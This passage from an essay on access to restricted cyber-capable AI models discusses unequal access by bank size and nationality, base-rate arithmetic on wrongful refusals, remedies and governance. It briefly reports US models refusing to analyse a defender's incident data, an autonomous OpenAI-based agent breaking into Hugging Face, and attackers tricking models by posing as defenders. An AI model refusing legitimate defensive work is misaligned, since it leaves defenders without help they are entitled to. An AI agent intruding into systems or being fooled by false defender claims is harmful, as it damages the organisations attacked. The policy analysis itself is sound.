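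A bank's size and country both affected its access. Abrol noted in *Why Mythos could destroy Britain's banking industry* that JPMorgan Chase was a launch partner while UK and European banks were reportedly still waiting. CNA reported that only a handful of the largest lenders in the US had access in May, and its sources said smaller banks also lacked the computing power to use the model. The large banks passed on some of their findings. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, but these went to organisations that already had access. Mike Krieger of Anthropic said the price had to encourage use while still funding the business.

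A company can also lack access when it most needs it. In July an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails* reports that leading US models refused to analyse data from the attack because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, instead. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

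Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions. But attackers have tricked models by posing as defenders, so removing the safeguards would help attackers too. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argued for controlling who gets which capabilities instead of applying the same refusals to everyone. The case also suggests that access rules need an emergency route, because a company under attack can't wait weeks for a review.

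Non-US governments had uneven access to Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, POLITICO spoke to officials from eight European cybersecurity agencies in April, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test Mythos, while the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it.

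Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed US government permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. OpenAI had already given the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access after the June order against foreign nationals, while the US companies Dragos and Cisco kept the preview version. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). It is hard to see how a European public agency posed more risk than a private US company, so nationality probably explains much of the delay.

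*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that the programme included no African organisation, and that this wasn't because Africans had failed to apply. Outsiders can't fully check this claim, because Anthropic didn't name the organisations it added in June.

Anthropic restricted access mainly because nobody had yet built safeguards precise enough to block attackers without blocking defenders. It also expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and wanted to give defenders a head start. Even so, it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the principle that access should reach defenders broadly but grow with trust and safeguards. These are good reasons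 to start small, but they don't justify giving one low-risk defender access months before another with the same need.

### How an average hides the burden

A check can look accurate and still refuse many honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them have bad intentions. The check refuses 95 of these 100, but it also refuses 10 per cent of the 9,900 honest applicants, or 990 people. Of the 1,085 people refused, fewer than one in eleven had bad intentions.

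Suppose 80 per cent of the honest applicants belong to a recognised institution, and the check works better for them because they have the required documents.

| Honest applicants | Number | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated | 7,920 | 396 | 5% |
| Unaffiliated | 1,980 | 594 | 30% |
| All | 9,900 | 990 | 10% |

The overall rate is still 10 per cent, but an honest applicant without an affiliation is six times as likely to be refused as one with an affiliation. Unaffiliated people make up a fifth of the honest applicants and three fifths of those wrongly refused. A developer that publishes only the overall rate would hide this difference.

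Accepting looser proof from unaffiliated applicants, such as a portfolio instead of an employment contract, can reduce wrongful refusals, but a portfolio is also easier to fake. Suppose the change lowers these applicants' wrongful refusal rate from 30 to 10 per cent, which admits 396 more honest people. If 60 of the 100 people with bad intentions apply as unaffiliated, and the check stops 80 per cent of them instead of 95, 12 get through instead of three.

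The change admits 44 more honest people for every extra impostor. That trade-off could be good for a query level but terrible for downloadable weights, which nobody can take back. Looser proof of status generally admits more honest outsiders and more impostors, and no definition of "researcher" removes this conflict. A developer can exclude fewer honest people and admit fewer impostors by gathering better evidence, for instance through an interview or a practical exercise, but this takes staff time.

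### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it improves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants can prepare, and outsiders can spot arbitrary decisions | Impostors learn what to fake |
| Reasons for refusal | Honest applicants can correct mistakes | Staff time, and some hints for impostors |
| Appeal | A second person can correct a wrong decision | More staff time, and delay |
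| Lower level during review | Useful work can start at once | Some exposure before the review ends |
| Sponsorship | Unaffiliated people get a route in | The sponsor takes on responsibility and may favour people it knows |
| Independent intermediary | The developer no longer chooses its critics | Money, scarce experts and possibly slow decisions |

The easiest remedies are to publish the criteria and tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. The developer can tell applicants they haven't shown that their storage is secure, for example, without revealing how it detects forged documents.

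If half of the 990 honest people in the example appealed, and each appeal took two hours, one full-time reviewer would need about six months. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend faster appeals for researchers, and suggest proof of affiliation as one way to qualify. That would help academics whose accounts a developer has wrongly suspended, but people whom the first check already treated worse would get the slower process. A registered research plan would be a fairer way to qualify, and the developer could compare it with the activity that triggered the suspension.

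Help Net Security reports that Anthropic already gives qualifying organisations Defense Access while it reviews their applications for Red Team Access. A penetration-testing firm can therefore analyse malware while it waits. This doesn't help individuals, who can't apply for Red Team Access.

A sponsor could be a university, a non-profit or a professional body. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a proposal from Longpre and colleagues in which several organisations each receive an API key, share access within their own networks and remain responsible for misuse. With several sponsors, an applicant whom one dislikes can try another.

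Small companies can also get help without being approved themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that approved security partners would build its cyber models into their products and services. A small hospital could then get a scan from a partner, but it would have to pay and let the partner see its security weaknesses. The arrangement wouldn't help an independent researcher who wants to study the model itself.

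For sudden shutdowns like the one in June, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes schemes that keep access open for national cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied states. Such a scheme might have spared ENISA the interruption, but it would do little for countries that the US doesn't count as allies, whose hospitals need protection just as much.

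### Who should decide

Developers know their models best, can see how people use them and can close an account within minutes. They also carry much of the blame if a user causes harm. But they profit from some applicants, and other applicants' findings may harm them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told POLITICO that he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risks of Mythos.

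Governments may have secret information about threats, and they can force a developer to admit a critic, but they also have national and political interests. When the Trump administration approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Companies outside the US have even less influence over an American official's decision. After the June order, a European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. The US "trusted partner" programme was still causing confusion in September, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

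An independent intermediary has less to gain than a developer from granting or refusing access. Harrington and Vermeulen discuss a proposal for a review board, with members from universities, industry, civil society and affected groups, that would recommend research projects to developers. Developers would still make the final decision, so they could turn away a critic, but only by rejecting the board's recommendation. Harrington and Vermeulen want to take that decision away from developers, by law if necessary.

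Their own report shows why a law might be necessary. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had voluntary agreements to test new models before release, but by April 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released models without giving it access. The companies complained that the institute hadn't explained its tests or how long they would take. Legal power doesn't guarantee access either, since the EU's public coordinators approved no requests for non-public platform data in almost a year.

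An intermediary, the developer and a government can share decisions about access. The intermediary could decide whether a researcher qualifies. The developer could still suspend an account immediately, provided it gives reasons and the intermediary reviews them within days. The government could block an applicant on specified security grounds, with a deadline and a way to challenge the decision. This requires more resources than letting the developer decide everything, so it makes most sense for access that researchers can't get elsewhere.

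### Data that would show whether a rule is fair

A developer should publish the number of applications, refusals and unfinished applications for each access level, broken down by affiliation, country and size of organisation. Unfinished applications matter because someone who can't pass the ID check may give up before getting a formal refusal. The developer should also publish the reasons for refusal, the waiting times and the results of appeals. Small groups may need to be combined to protect privacy.

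Groups may have different refusal rates because they differ in risk or need, so a gap alone doesn't prove unfairness. An independent reviewer could reassess a random sample of refusals from each group, without seeing the applicant's employer or country unless the risk depends on it. With the developer's prior agreement, the reviewer could also submit pairs of test applications that are identical except that only one applicant has an affiliation. If the developer's staff accept far more of the applications with an affiliation, risk and need can't explain the difference.

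Misuse among approved users is harder to interpret. If one in 1,000 users misuses access, a group of 300 has a 74 per cent chance (0.999^300) of containing no misusers. Finding no misuse among 300 unaffiliated researchers therefore wouldn't show that accepting looser proof is safe. The developer would need several years of records, or pooled records from several companies, to compare groups with confidence.

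Application records also leave out people who never applied because of the price, the language of the form or a ban on their country. A survey of security researchers and small firms could cover what access they needed, whether they applied and, if not, what stopped them.
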